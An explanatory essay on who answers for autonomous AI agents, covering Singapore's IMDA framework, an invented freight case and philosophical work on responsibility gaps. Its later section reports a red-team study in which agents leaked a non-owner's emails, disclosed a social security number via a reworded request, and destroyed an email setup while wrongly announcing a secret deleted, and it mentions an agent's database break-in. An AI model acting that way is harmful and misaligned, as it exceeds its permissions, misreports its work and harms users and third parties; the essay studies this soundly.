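# Can humans remain fully accountable for what autonomous AI agents do?

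## What does it mean for a person to be accountable for what an AI agent does?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal someone has set. Companies use agents to write code, deal with customers and order goods. Since an agent works out many of the steps itself, it sometimes does things that nobody asked for or expected, some of which hurt people. The question of accountability is who must explain the harm and who must bear the consequences.

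Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives one of the plainer official answers in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written for organisations that want to use agents. Under the framework, the organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee it remain accountable for its actions, even when it acts autonomously. This rule seems to allow no exceptions, but two people who agree with it may still mean different things by it, because "accountable" and "no exceptions" each have several meanings.

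### Agents and chatbots

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) recounts how MyCity, a chatbot New York City launched to advise people on running a business, told business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. This was bad advice, but an owner had to act on it before any worker lost money. An agent with access to the payroll could have made the deduction itself.

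An agent gets this reach mostly from the software around its model. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for agents, describes this software as "scaffolding" that connects the model to web browsers, databases and other tools. In a run, the model typically reads its goal and standing instructions, writes out a series of steps, and calls a tool to carry out the first. It then reads the result, revises the plan if necessary and continues. Agents usually also have a log of what they did, and controls that block some actions or require a human's approval for them.

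A mistake early in a run can cause errors in later steps. IMDA gives the example of an agent that makes up an inventory figure, which later leads to orders for far too much stock or far too little. Agents can also hand work to other agents. Jordi Weinstock, a senior adviser at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Farrar that one agent may split a task among thousands of subagents, and that by the end no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided which part.

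### Autonomy and action-space

Calling an agent "powerful" can refer to its action-space or its autonomy. Its action-space is the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow it to take. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach its goal, without step-by-step human direction. Either one can be large while the other is small. In IMDA's example, a software engineering agent that can freely search and read any file, but can't change one, has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. If it can browse the web and modify files, but needs a person's approval at each step, it has a large action-space and little autonomy.

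In IMDA's list of risk factors, the scope of an agent's actions affects how bad a mistake can get, and its autonomy affects how likely a mistake is. This matters for blame because giving an agent the company's payment details and telling it to use its own judgment are separate decisions, which different people may well have made.

Autonomy depends partly on the instructions, since a detailed procedure leaves less to decide than a bare goal does. It also depends on how closely a human is involved. IMDA distinguishes four levels:

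- Agent proposes, human operates: a person reviews and approves every action.
- Agent and human collaborate: the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
- Agent operates, human approves: the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.
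- Agent operates, human observes: the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

One agent can operate at different levels for different tasks. In an IMDA case study, the software company Dayos lets its IT agent handle password resets and similar requests without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. These requests make up about 60 per cent of its tickets, and all the actions involved are reversible. For another 30 per cent, the agent works out a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the rest, such as security changes.

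Observing agents from a distance only makes sense if they can do real work alone, and by late 2026 they often can. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI reported in November that agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. But they are not reliable. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the research group expects of its employees. A company can therefore have good reason to leave an agent alone and still be unpleasantly surprised by the result.

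### A spoiled shipment

In an invented case, a freight company in Singapore tells its AI purchasing agent to cut shipping costs and lets it pay without approval. An operations manager switches the agent on. The agent cancels a reliable carrier and books one that nobody has vetted. Medicines worth S$1,000,000 spoil, and they belong to a clinic that had no contract with the freight company.

The agent had a bare goal, many possible actions and no need for approval, which puts it at the "agent operates, human observes" end of the scale. Nobody ordered it to change carriers, but changing carriers is a fairly obvious way to save money, which somebody did order it to do.

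Several parties stand behind the booking. The model developer is the company that trained the underlying AI model. The system provider built the purchasing agent on top of that model. The freight company is the deployer, the organisation that put the agent to work for its own purposes. An overseer is the person assigned to approve, watch or stop an agent's actions, and the operations manager is the nearest thing to one in this story, although switching an agent on is not the same as watching it. The clinic is the injured third party. (The new carrier may owe the clinic something too, but that would not settle who answers for hiring it.)

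Real arrangements are often more complicated. A company that builds its own agent is both system provider and deployer, and IMDA also counts the firms that supply platforms and tools. Interface points out that with so many parties involved, it can be hard to prove that the conduct of any one of them led to the harm. It adds that deployers often bear an unfair share of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power when the contracts are drawn up.

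### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, accountability and liability are different things, though the words are near-synonyms in everyday English and often in official documents. Responsibility means being the proper target of praise or blame for an outcome. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome to others and accept consequences for it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or undergo punishment.

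Each can occur without the others. A hiker who walks past a stranger drowning in a shallow pond deserves blame. But the hiker is not liable, because English common law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers, and does not have to report to any board or inquiry. A minister who has to explain to parliament a blunder that officials made before she took office is accountable for it, and may even have to resign, though she did nothing wrong and no court would make her pay.

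Lawyers are familiar with cases in which someone is liable without owing an explanation or deserving blame. Suppose a demolition firm takes every precaution and its blasting still cracks a neighbour's wall. Under negligence, the ordinary standard, the firm is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which Interface says usually covers abnormally dangerous activities, the firm is liable however careful it was. It must pay the neighbour for the damage, even though it owes no explanation and nobody need think worse of it.

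Singapore's agencies seem to separate responsibility from liability. On 6 November 2026, IMDA and two other government bodies issued advice to consumers who use personal agents, which can manage email or make bookings. According to AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026), users remain responsible for what their agents do, but whether they are liable depends on the circumstances and the law. "Responsible" here probably means something close to "accountable", since the agencies can hardly have meant that every user deserves blame for every mistake an agent makes.

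EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026) reports the same advice as making users responsible for how they use the tools, which is a much weaker claim than making them responsible for what the agent does. A user might connect a single low-risk account, check the agent's activity regularly, and still find that it has leaked a friend's address. This user would have little to answer for under the weaker claim, because they used the tool well, but would be responsible for the leak under the stronger one.

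In the freight case, too, the three can fall on different people. The manager may have to explain the booking to the directors without deserving blame for it. The company may or may not owe the clinic money. Perhaps nobody meets the conditions for blame, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

### Four meanings of "absolute"

If absolute accountability is accountability without exceptions, it matters which exceptions one wants to rule out. There are at least four claims that a person might have in mind:

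1. Someone always answers. Whenever an agent does harm, at least one person or organisation has to answer for it.
2. The agent's autonomy is no excuse. Nobody gets off by pointing out that the agent made the decision alone.
3. Having taken care is no excuse. A party that did everything one could reasonably ask still has to answer.
4. A named human being answers, and not only an organisation.

Jasmin Lau, Singapore's senior minister of state for digital development and information, has endorsed the idea that someone always answers for what an agent does. "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," Lau told Parliament on 4 November 2026, as AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports. Lau described the government's task as making sure that someone stands behind every agent. Calling it a task seems right, since nothing about agents guarantees that such a person exists,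 and a government has to arrange for one.

It is easier to accept that an agent's autonomy doesn't excuse its owner. Nobody at New York's City Hall wrote code telling the MyCity chatbot to approve of employers who skim tips, but it would be strange if that excused the city. Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues, whose work Farrar describes, compare AI systems to animals in medieval English law. A low-risk chatbot with a clear owner is like a pet dog, and its owner must put right any damage it does. But in their view, responsibility is diffuse when a system has no clear owner, such as an openly available model that thousands of developers have copied and modified, unless a creator was malicious or extremely careless. It is therefore consistent to hold that autonomy never excuses an owner and that some agents have no owner.

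One can also accept care as an excuse while rejecting autonomy. Negligence law takes roughly this approach. The freight company could not excuse itself by saying "the agent did it", but it could try to show that it had tested the agent properly and had no reason to foresee a booking like this. Someone who thinks the company should pay regardless wants strict liability. They can consistently want it for compensation but not for blame, because making a careful firm compensate a clinic is very different from condemning a careful person.

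If answering for a harm means paying for it, however, requiring someone always to answer conflicts with letting care count as an excuse. If everyone involved was careful and the medicines spoiled anyway, excusing them all would leave nobody to pay. For someone to answer in that case, at least one careful party would have to pay. The conflict disappears if answering means only giving an explanation, but an explanation is not much use to a clinic that has to replace its stock.

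Holding a named person accountable for an agent may be unfair to that person. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, is building an internal registry that will help public bodies track their agents and the officers responsible for them, according to AsiaOne. Naming someone is appealing because when only "the company" is accountable, it may be that no person inside it ever has to answer. But the person named may be someone junior who never saw the agent's action and could not have predicted it. Someone might accept that the freight company should pay the clinic in full and still think it wrong to hold the operations manager responsible for the loss.

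The manager switched on an agent but did not choose a carrier. The freight company wanted lower costs and had promised the clinic nothing. The clinic had no say in any of it and has lost S$1,000,000 worth of medicines. Who is accountable for the loss?

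## What does Singapore's framework require, and whom does it bind?

IMDA's framework is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, and it is not legally binding. But ministers cite its central principle, that humans stay accountable for what agents do, as one that already applies in Singapore. So the framework's wording matters, as do the other rules that have more force.

### The versions

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. After more than 60 companies sent comments, IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. The new version has case studies from companies, a section on what can go wrong when many agents interact, and more advice on catching overseers who approve actions without checking them. None of the changes IMDA lists alters the principle.

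Version 1.5 was still the current text on 30 July, when the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners summarised it in *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Since then the government has mostly added separate documents. In October IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents, after reports of agents acting in unintended ways (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*).

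In early October, an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian national healthcare database prompted questions in Singapore's Parliament. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, answered that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents, and that the government is reviewing how to strengthen them as agents become more autonomous (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

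### The principle

IMDA and its parent ministry, MDDI, both hold humans accountable for what AI agents do. MDDI's launch release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), states that "humans are ultimately accountable". In the framework's overview, IMDA writes that "while agents may act autonomously, human responsibility continues to apply". At the start of section 2.2, IMDA adds that deploying organisations "and the humans who oversee them remain accountable for the agents' actions". A later section extends human accountability to end users.

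The framework never uses the word "absolute". The closest term is perhaps "ultimately", which is weaker because it mainly indicates where accountability ends up.

These versions also differ on who is accountable. "Humans" could be anyone, while section 2.2 names two parties, one of which, the deployer, is an organisation, so a principle about human accountability applies largely to companies. In the freight case, section 2.2 covers the company as deployer, and also the operations manager, if switching on an agent makes someone an overseer. IMDA does not explain whether the two answer for the same things or to the same people. The sensible arrangement would be for the manager to answer to the directors and the company to answer to the clinic, but IMDA does not specify this.

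### Dividing up the work

IMDA's first recommendation under section 2.2 is to decide in advance who does what. It offers an illustration with four groups:

- Key decision makers, such as the board and department heads, set the goals for using agents, decide which uses to permit and what data agents may reach, and settle how problems get escalated.
- Product teams design the agent, test it, monitor it after launch and teach people to use it.
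- Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and regularly attack the system themselves to find its weaknesses.
- Users attend training, follow the usage policies and report faults promptly.

If the freight company had done this, its directors would have had to decide explicitly that a purchasing agent could spend money unsupervised. That would help an investigator afterwards. But the list divides up tasks, and the medicines could still spoil even if every group did its task properly.

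The accountancy firm PwC comes closer to naming someone who is accountable for the whole. Its Singapore office uses three coordinated agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the job is suitable for agents and remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring enough human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, and an in-house unit called AI Factory builds and maintains the system. Staff must check and approve each draft before using it.

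This allocation is clear, but the case is easy because PwC's agents write drafts, and a person reads each draft before anyone relies on it. If a bad paragraph does harm, an identifiable person has approved it. When a purchasing agent books a carrier, no one reviews the booking before it takes effect.

Responsibility is harder to divide when outside suppliers are involved. IMDA advises deployers to set out each party's obligations on security, performance and data protection in their contracts. If a contract leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether it can tolerate the risk. The deployer should also ask for logs of what the agent did and disclosures about its capabilities and data handling. If the supplier won't provide them, IMDA suggests using a different product or giving the agent less to do. The drug company MSD restricts agents that come with bought software by default, confining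 them to the vendor's own systems.

The deployer remains accountable under a contract of this kind, which IMDA presents as a way for it to "fulfil its own accountability". The freight company might recover some money from the firm that built its agent, but under the framework it would still have to answer to the clinic itself. This is hard on small deployers, which often have too little bargaining power to get the terms IMDA recommends. In effect, the framework advises them to limit what they use agents for.

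### Identity and authority

Nobody can answer for an agent's action until someone knows which agent acted and on whose behalf. IMDA therefore wants each agent to have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and each organisation to keep a central register of its agents and their permissions. The records should also show whether an agent acted independently, for a particular employee, or in some other capacity.

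Under the framework, each agent's identity should be traceable to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". Only one of these is a person. A supervising agent can't be held accountable, so an investigator who traced an identity to one would have to keep going until they reached a person or a department.

IMDA also has a rule of thumb that people should not be able to give an agent permission to do what they may not do themselves. If the operations manager may sign contracts worth up to S$20,000, an agent acting for the manager may not sign one for S$50,000. Without such a rule, people could get around their own limits by using an agent. Ravi Menon, a former head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, thinks similarly about clients' money. He asked why an agent should get looser limits than an experienced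 portfolio manager, according to Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*.

The rule's weakness is that human limits partly rely on human slowness. A manager who can sign contracts worth up to S$20,000 each is unlikely to sign fifty in an afternoon. An agent could, committing the company to S$1,000,000 without exceeding its authority. IMDA also advises that permissions should be narrow, expire and not pass from one agent to another, which helps. Its case study of Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, addresses the problem directly. Each month, the company's human resources director issues its payroll agent a new authorisation that caps the whole transfer. Specialised hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks any that fall outside it.

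IMDA concedes that current identity systems work poorly when one agent acts for several people with different permissions, or when an agent creates other agents to help it. AsiaOne reports that IMDA and several internet companies are exploring whether the system that matches website names to addresses could also identify agents. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports that MAS is planning a common "know your agent" protocol for banks and their customers' agents. Until such a system exists, a business that deals with a stranger's agent may have trouble finding out whom the agent represents.

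### Approvals

IMDA wants organisations to decide which actions need a person's approval before the agent takes them. It suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. The same goes for actions that are unusual for the agent, such as picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own checkpoints.

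The freight company could not claim to have followed this framework. It let the agent pay without approval, although IMDA lists payments as irreversible actions. One of IMDA's levels of human involvement does let an agent make payments below a set amount on its own. Hiring an unvetted carrier also arguably counts as unusual.

IMDA also says that a request for approval should be short and make the risk clear, because few people will read a long log. For high-risk actions, the company can require the overseer to write down a reason before deciding. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands in plain language before an engineer decides whether to approve them. It can read files without approval, but permission to edit them lasts only one session. If a later command resembles one the engineer has already allowed but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can require approval again.

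IMDA wants the software around the agent to enforce these approvals where possible. If "ask first" is only written into the agent's instructions, an attacker may bypass it or the agent may "forget" it.

Human approval provides little oversight if the approver has stopped paying attention, so IMDA recommends tracking how often overseers reject or modify what an agent proposes and how long they take to decide. Someone who approves 400 requests in a row at two seconds each is probably not reading them. A low rejection rate alone is harder to interpret, because the overseer of a very good agent would also have little to reject. IMDA calls a low rate only a possible sign of rubber-stamping, and it leaves open how well such audits keep people alert.

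The framework also says that overseers need to know the subject. A person who uses an agent to write software may lack the skill to judge the code. Reading the agent's account of its reasoning is not a reliable substitute for that skill because, as IMDA notes, the account may not accurately explain what the agent did.

IMDA recommends refusing an agent's action by default when no supervisor is reachable, or when the action is new and nobody has set an approval policy for it. This is one of the better ideas in the framework, because a lack of objection never counts as permission. But the more broadly people write the approval policies, the fewer actions this default blocks. A policy that allowed the agent to "book carriers" would have covered the carrier that spoiled the medicines, though nobody had that carrier in mind.

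### Oversight at scale

All this checking takes time, and companies usually adopt agents to save time. IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale" and says organisations need to strike a balance.

Dayos, the software company whose agent handles IT requests, offers one example of the balance. Before launch, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review every step. It used the scores to decide which requests the agent may handle without an engineer, and these turned out to be the majority. The designated reviewer checks only a cross-section of them in biweekly audits, so no engineer ever sees most of what the agent does.

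Financial firms face the same difficulty at higher speed. In July, MAS and a group of firms published a white paper on safeguards for agents in finance, because agents increasingly act "at speeds beyond practical human oversight", according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). The white paper proposes checkpoints that verify and record each action before it happens and make sure it stays within the agent's mandate and risk limits. People would still set the limits but would not watch the agents act.

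People see less and less of what agents do, but IMDA does not reduce people's accountability to match. I don't think this is a contradiction for organisations. They can be accountable for actions they didn't see, just as restaurant owners are accountable for food they never saw leave the kitchen.

 

The people who ran the restaurant chose the cooks, set the rules and could have closed for the night. The freight company likewise chose the agent, gave it a goal and could have switched it off. IMDA also acknowledges that some risk remains after every precaution, and tells organisations to decide whether they can tolerate it. People make that decision and can be asked to defend it.

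An individual overseer, such as the reviewer at Dayos, can fairly answer for the quality of the audits, but it would be strange to make them answer for a botched request that was never in the sample, especially if somebody else chose the agent and set its limits. Yet section 2.2 makes overseers accountable for "the agents' actions", not only for how well they oversee them. Taken literally, this is more than IMDA's own account of oversight can justify.

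### What the framework leaves out

Suppose the freight company had followed all of IMDA's advice. Its directors approved the agent's use, its product team tested the agent, and a trained overseer read the request to change carriers and reasonably approved it, but the medicines still spoiled. The framework does not address whether anyone would owe the clinic S$1,000,000.

IMDA does not specify who compensates an injured third party, what standard of care applies, or whether a company that took every recommended step has a defence. It mentions liability only in passing, when it includes actions that may trigger liability in a list of those that need approval. Ignoring the framework carries no penalty, and its main provision for someone unhappy with an agent's decision is a human contact point at the organisation.

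These omissions are understandable, since a guide to good practice is not the place to rewrite the law of negligence. But a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care might look at IMDA's recommendations, and a company that had skipped most of them would need to explain why. The judge would not be required to consider the guide, and a company that followed it could still lose.

### The rules that do bind

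Some of Singapore's existing laws apply to agents without mentioning them. Under the Personal Data Protection Act, an organisation is responsible for personal data in its possession or under its control, whatever software it uses to handle the data. It must also designate at least one individual to see that it complies, but keeps its own duties. This law would apply if the freight company's agent leaked customers' addresses. The Cybersecurity Act requires owners of critical computer systems, such as those behind power and water supplies, to report certain incidents. Neither law would much help a clinic with spoiled medicines, which would have to rely on the general law of negligence. Contract law also binds deployers, and Singapore's courts have ruled on contracts that software made without human involvement.

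On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued more specific guidelines on managing AI risk for all financial institutions, including banks and insurers. The guidelines cover all kinds of AI. They take effect on 7 October 2027, and institutions have until October 2028 to meet some of the expectations (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). MAS expects boards and senior management to oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, and it plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful. *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (CNA, 2026) reports that institutions will also be accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate if they use it in the services they deliver.

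Even MAS's guidelines are not quite binding law. Breaching one is not an offence in itself, though it can affect how MAS assesses an institution's risk. A bank has strong reasons to care about its regulator's opinion, so the guidelines will probably have more effect on banks than IMDA's framework has on a freight company. But the duty they create is to MAS, and they do not give an injured customer a right to compensation.

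Neither document covers people who run agents for private purposes. The consumer advice of 6 November is meant for them, but it is also only advice. According to EconoTimes, the agencies recommend that users make an agent pause for approval before significant actions, and warn them against treating agents as "human assistants".

### Earlier statements of the principle

The idea that humans must remain accountable predates Singapore's framework. In 2019, parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for a responsible chain of human command and control. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, adopted by its member states in 2021, is broader. It holds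 that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability, and that it should always be possible to attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity. Neither text is a binding treaty. UNESCO is more explicit than IMDA that someone must always be accountable, and it openly accepts that this may be a company. The weapons principles lean more towards individuals, which suits armies because they already have a chain of command. A company that buys an agent from one firm, built on another firm's model, has no such chain unless it creates one.

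### Which kind of "absolute"?

IMDA's framework most clearly supports the claim that an agent's autonomy does not excuse people from responsibility. It states that human responsibility continues when agents act autonomously, and nothing else in the framework qualifies this.

Singapore's framework largely supports the claim that someone is always accountable for what an agent does. Any organisation that deploys an agent is accountable for it, so every agent with a known deployer has at least one accountable party. But IMDA wrote the framework for organisations, and its principle is of little use when nobody can establish who deployed the agent.

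IMDA's wording leaves it unclear whether a company is excused if it took care. The phrase "remain accountable" has no exception for careful companies. However, IMDA also writes about "fulfilling" accountability, and a person normally fulfils a duty by doing what it requires, which suggests that a company could meet its obligation by taking all the right steps. A careful company would presumably still owe an explanation, but IMDA does not address whether it would owe money.

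The claim that a named person must answer for an agent's actions has the least support. PwC has a use case owner, and IMDA wants users to have a human to contact, but an agent's identity may be traceable only to a department. The operations manager might well be accountable as an overseer, but the freight company would also be accountable, and IMDA gives it no way to transfer its accountability to the manager.

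## Who is responsible for an action that nobody ordered or foresaw?

IMDA's principle concerns accountability, which is easier to establish than responsibility in the sense of deserving blame. A person who did not order an action and could not have foreseen it normally doesn't deserve blame for it. If that is true of everyone involved with an agent, the agent can cause harm that nobody is to blame for. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about how often this happens and whether it matters.

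### Control and knowledge

Most theories of blame include two conditions, both of which go back to Aristotle. People deserve blame only for what they could have prevented (the control condition), and only if they knew the facts that made their action harmful (the knowledge condition). A driver who crashes during a first epileptic seizure is therefore not to blame, and neither is a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the vial.

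These excuses have limits. A driver can't use the seizure as an excuse if a doctor had told them to stop driving, and a nurse who never reads labels can't blame the label. They are to blame because of an earlier choice, made when they still had control and could have found out the facts. Much of the dispute about AI is over how far back such blame can be traced.

With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets the two conditions. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gives the example of a candle. If the owner burns down the house while using it normally, the owner is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. But sometimes nobody meets either condition. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is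 responsible, and society bears the cost.

### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, argued in 2004 that learning machines would make such cases common. The argument has roughly six premises:

1. It is unjust to blame people for a machine's behaviour unless they had enough control over it, which requires being able to predict it.
2. The makers of a learning machine do not write its behaviour line by line. If it runs on a neural network, they cannot read off what it has learned or check it for errors.
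3. Its surroundings shape its behaviour as well as its makers do.
4. It has to learn while it operates, so it will make mistakes while it operates.
5. Human supervision is often impossible, because the machine has better information or works too fast, or because avoiding the need for an expert was the point of building it.
6. Society will not give such machines up.

Blaming anyone would therefore be unjust for a growing class of harms. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. In one example, a building's elevators adjust themselves to the flow of passengers and leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

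The fourth premise fits today's agents only loosely. Many run on a model that does not change while in use, although an agent that keeps notes and can edit its own instructions may drift in a similar way. The first premise is more doubtful because it depends on what exactly a person must be able to predict. Drunk drivers cannot predict which pedestrian they will hit, but nobody thinks this excuses them. Matthias considers statistical prediction but dismisses it because a good average does not rule out error. That is true, but blame has never required certainty. Matthias even allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers.

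In the freight case, the operations manager could not have predicted that the agent would book this carrier for this shipment. It was much easier to predict that an agent told to cut costs and free to pay anyone would eventually hire a cheap, bad carrier.

### Sparrow's killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects each.

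The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and a system that learns from experience will make choices they did not intend, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon out, just as an officer does when firing artillery that may land off target. But if the weapon, unlike a shell, really chooses its target, Sparrow thinks it eventually becomes unfair to blame the officer for the choice. The machine can't be held responsible either, because nobody can punish it. Since a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths in it, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

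Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to bear full responsibility. The comparison may not help the argument. If a warlord armed children, most people would blame him for the killings that followed as well as for the recruiting, even if the children picked their own targets.

Sparrow's conclusion also depends on a strong kind of autonomy, in which a machine acts on goals of its own. Sparrow accepts that the weapons of 2007 lacked this autonomy and resembled other long-range weapons that can go astray. The freight company's agent was pursuing the company's goal of lower shipping costs, so it is hard for the company to deny responsibility for the result.

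### Four gaps

Matthias and Sparrow both wrote about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI can also weaken three other forms of responsibility, even when the system does not learn. The question of who is responsible in the freight case has a different answer for each of the four forms.

A culpability gap exists when harm results from wrong or avoidable conduct, but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The freight company has no such excuse, so there is no gap in this case. It gave an agent only a goal and let it spend money without approval and hire carriers that nobody had vetted, which is a familiar kind of carelessness.

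A moral accountability gap exists when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example is a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because an opaque system produced it. The operations manager is partly in this position. The manager can explain why the company wanted to save money, and may be able to see from the logs which carriers the agent compared, but may still not know why the agent chose this one, even if it offers a reason.

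The third gap is in public accountability, the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to citizens. When software takes over decisions that officials used to make, much of the discretion moves to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of failures in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits, which contractors could not or would not explain. This gap does not arise for a private freight company, but it would if a health ministry had used the same agent to ship the same medicines.

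Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm. There is a gap when the people who have this duty don't realise it, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it. The freight company probably had this gap from the day it switched the agent on. The manager may have assumed that the agent's builders had restricted it to vetted carriers, while the builders assumed that the customer would set its own limits. Both assumptions are understandable, but they meant that nobody checked.

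### Many hands

Political theorists noticed long before the debate about learning machines that large organisations can do harm without any one member seeming to be at fault. Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. Each person contributes a little, knows only part of what is happening, and can blame someone else.

AI increases the number of people and organisations that contribute to an action. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example of a partly automated car, these include the driver, the manufacturer, a firm that supplies the digital systems, another that supplies the machine learning, the other drivers whose data trained it, and the bodies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Agents can involve still more people by hiring them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how an agent could commit a crime by splitting it into errands and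 paying people on labour-hire platforms to run them. Each worker might see only an innocent delivery.

The problem of many hands differs from Matthias's problem, in which nobody can predict the machine. With many hands, every step might be predictable to someone, but no one person's contribution seems enough to deserve blame for the whole. It can also be hard to tell whether nobody is to blame or the blame is just hard to trace. If ten people each skip a small check, each has done something a little wrong, no matter how many others were involved.

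Nor is it safe to assume that there must be one culprit. If two commands would each have caused an accident alone, removing either would have made no difference. A method that Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use for analysing failures among several agents gives each of the two a degree of responsibility of one half, which seems more sensible than picking one of them. (The degrees need not add up to one, so they are not shares of a bill.)

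### A case with several candidates

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small group of agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Each had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions, but other people could also talk to the agents, and the agents often obeyed them. One agent gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that researcher. Another refused to reveal a social security number when asked directly, then disclosed it when asked for the emails that contained it. The agents also refused a number of harmful requests. The experiment was designed to find weaknesses in early prototypes, so it does not show how often such failures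 occur.

In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent told it a secret and then asked it to delete the email that mentioned it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After some pressure, it offered to reset its whole email setup instead, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked for confirmation, and the researcher gave it. The agent wiped the setup, lost access to its email and announced that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email company's server. The owner had to reinstall everything.

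Several people could be to blame. The requester asked for the deletion and twice approved a drastic step on someone else's system. The owner had set up an agent that took orders from strangers. The laboratory that deployed the agents had given this one the ability to destroy its email setup but no way to delete a single message. The developer of the model might also share the blame, since its training presumably made the agent so compliant. Shapira and colleagues leave open who was responsible.

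The control and knowledge conditions help here. The requester had the most control and knowledge at the moment that mattered, because the agent had explained the step and waited for an answer. The owner knew nothing of the exchange until it was over. The laboratory knew less about the particular event but had more control over what could happen at all. All three bear some responsibility, though none of them did anything seriously wrong in an experiment designed to break things.

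The case supports Kiener's argument in *AI and Responsibility* that AI tends to produce an abundance of responsible parties rather than a gap in responsibility. This usefully corrects Matthias, but the abundance is also a problem. Each party has an incentive to blame the others, and a victim who has to choose among them may end up unable to hold any of them responsible.

### Blame for switching it on

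Perhaps the simplest reply to Matthias is that whoever chose to deploy the system is to blame. They knew they could not predict what it would do, and they had control over whether to deploy it.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to identify the risks. When it injures bystanders, the engineer is obviously to blame, despite having been unable to predict what the vehicle would do. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious, and challenges those who believe in gaps to describe such a case. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and deny that there are any gaps, arguing that a harm caused by a machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of the people who designed, built or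 regulated the machine.

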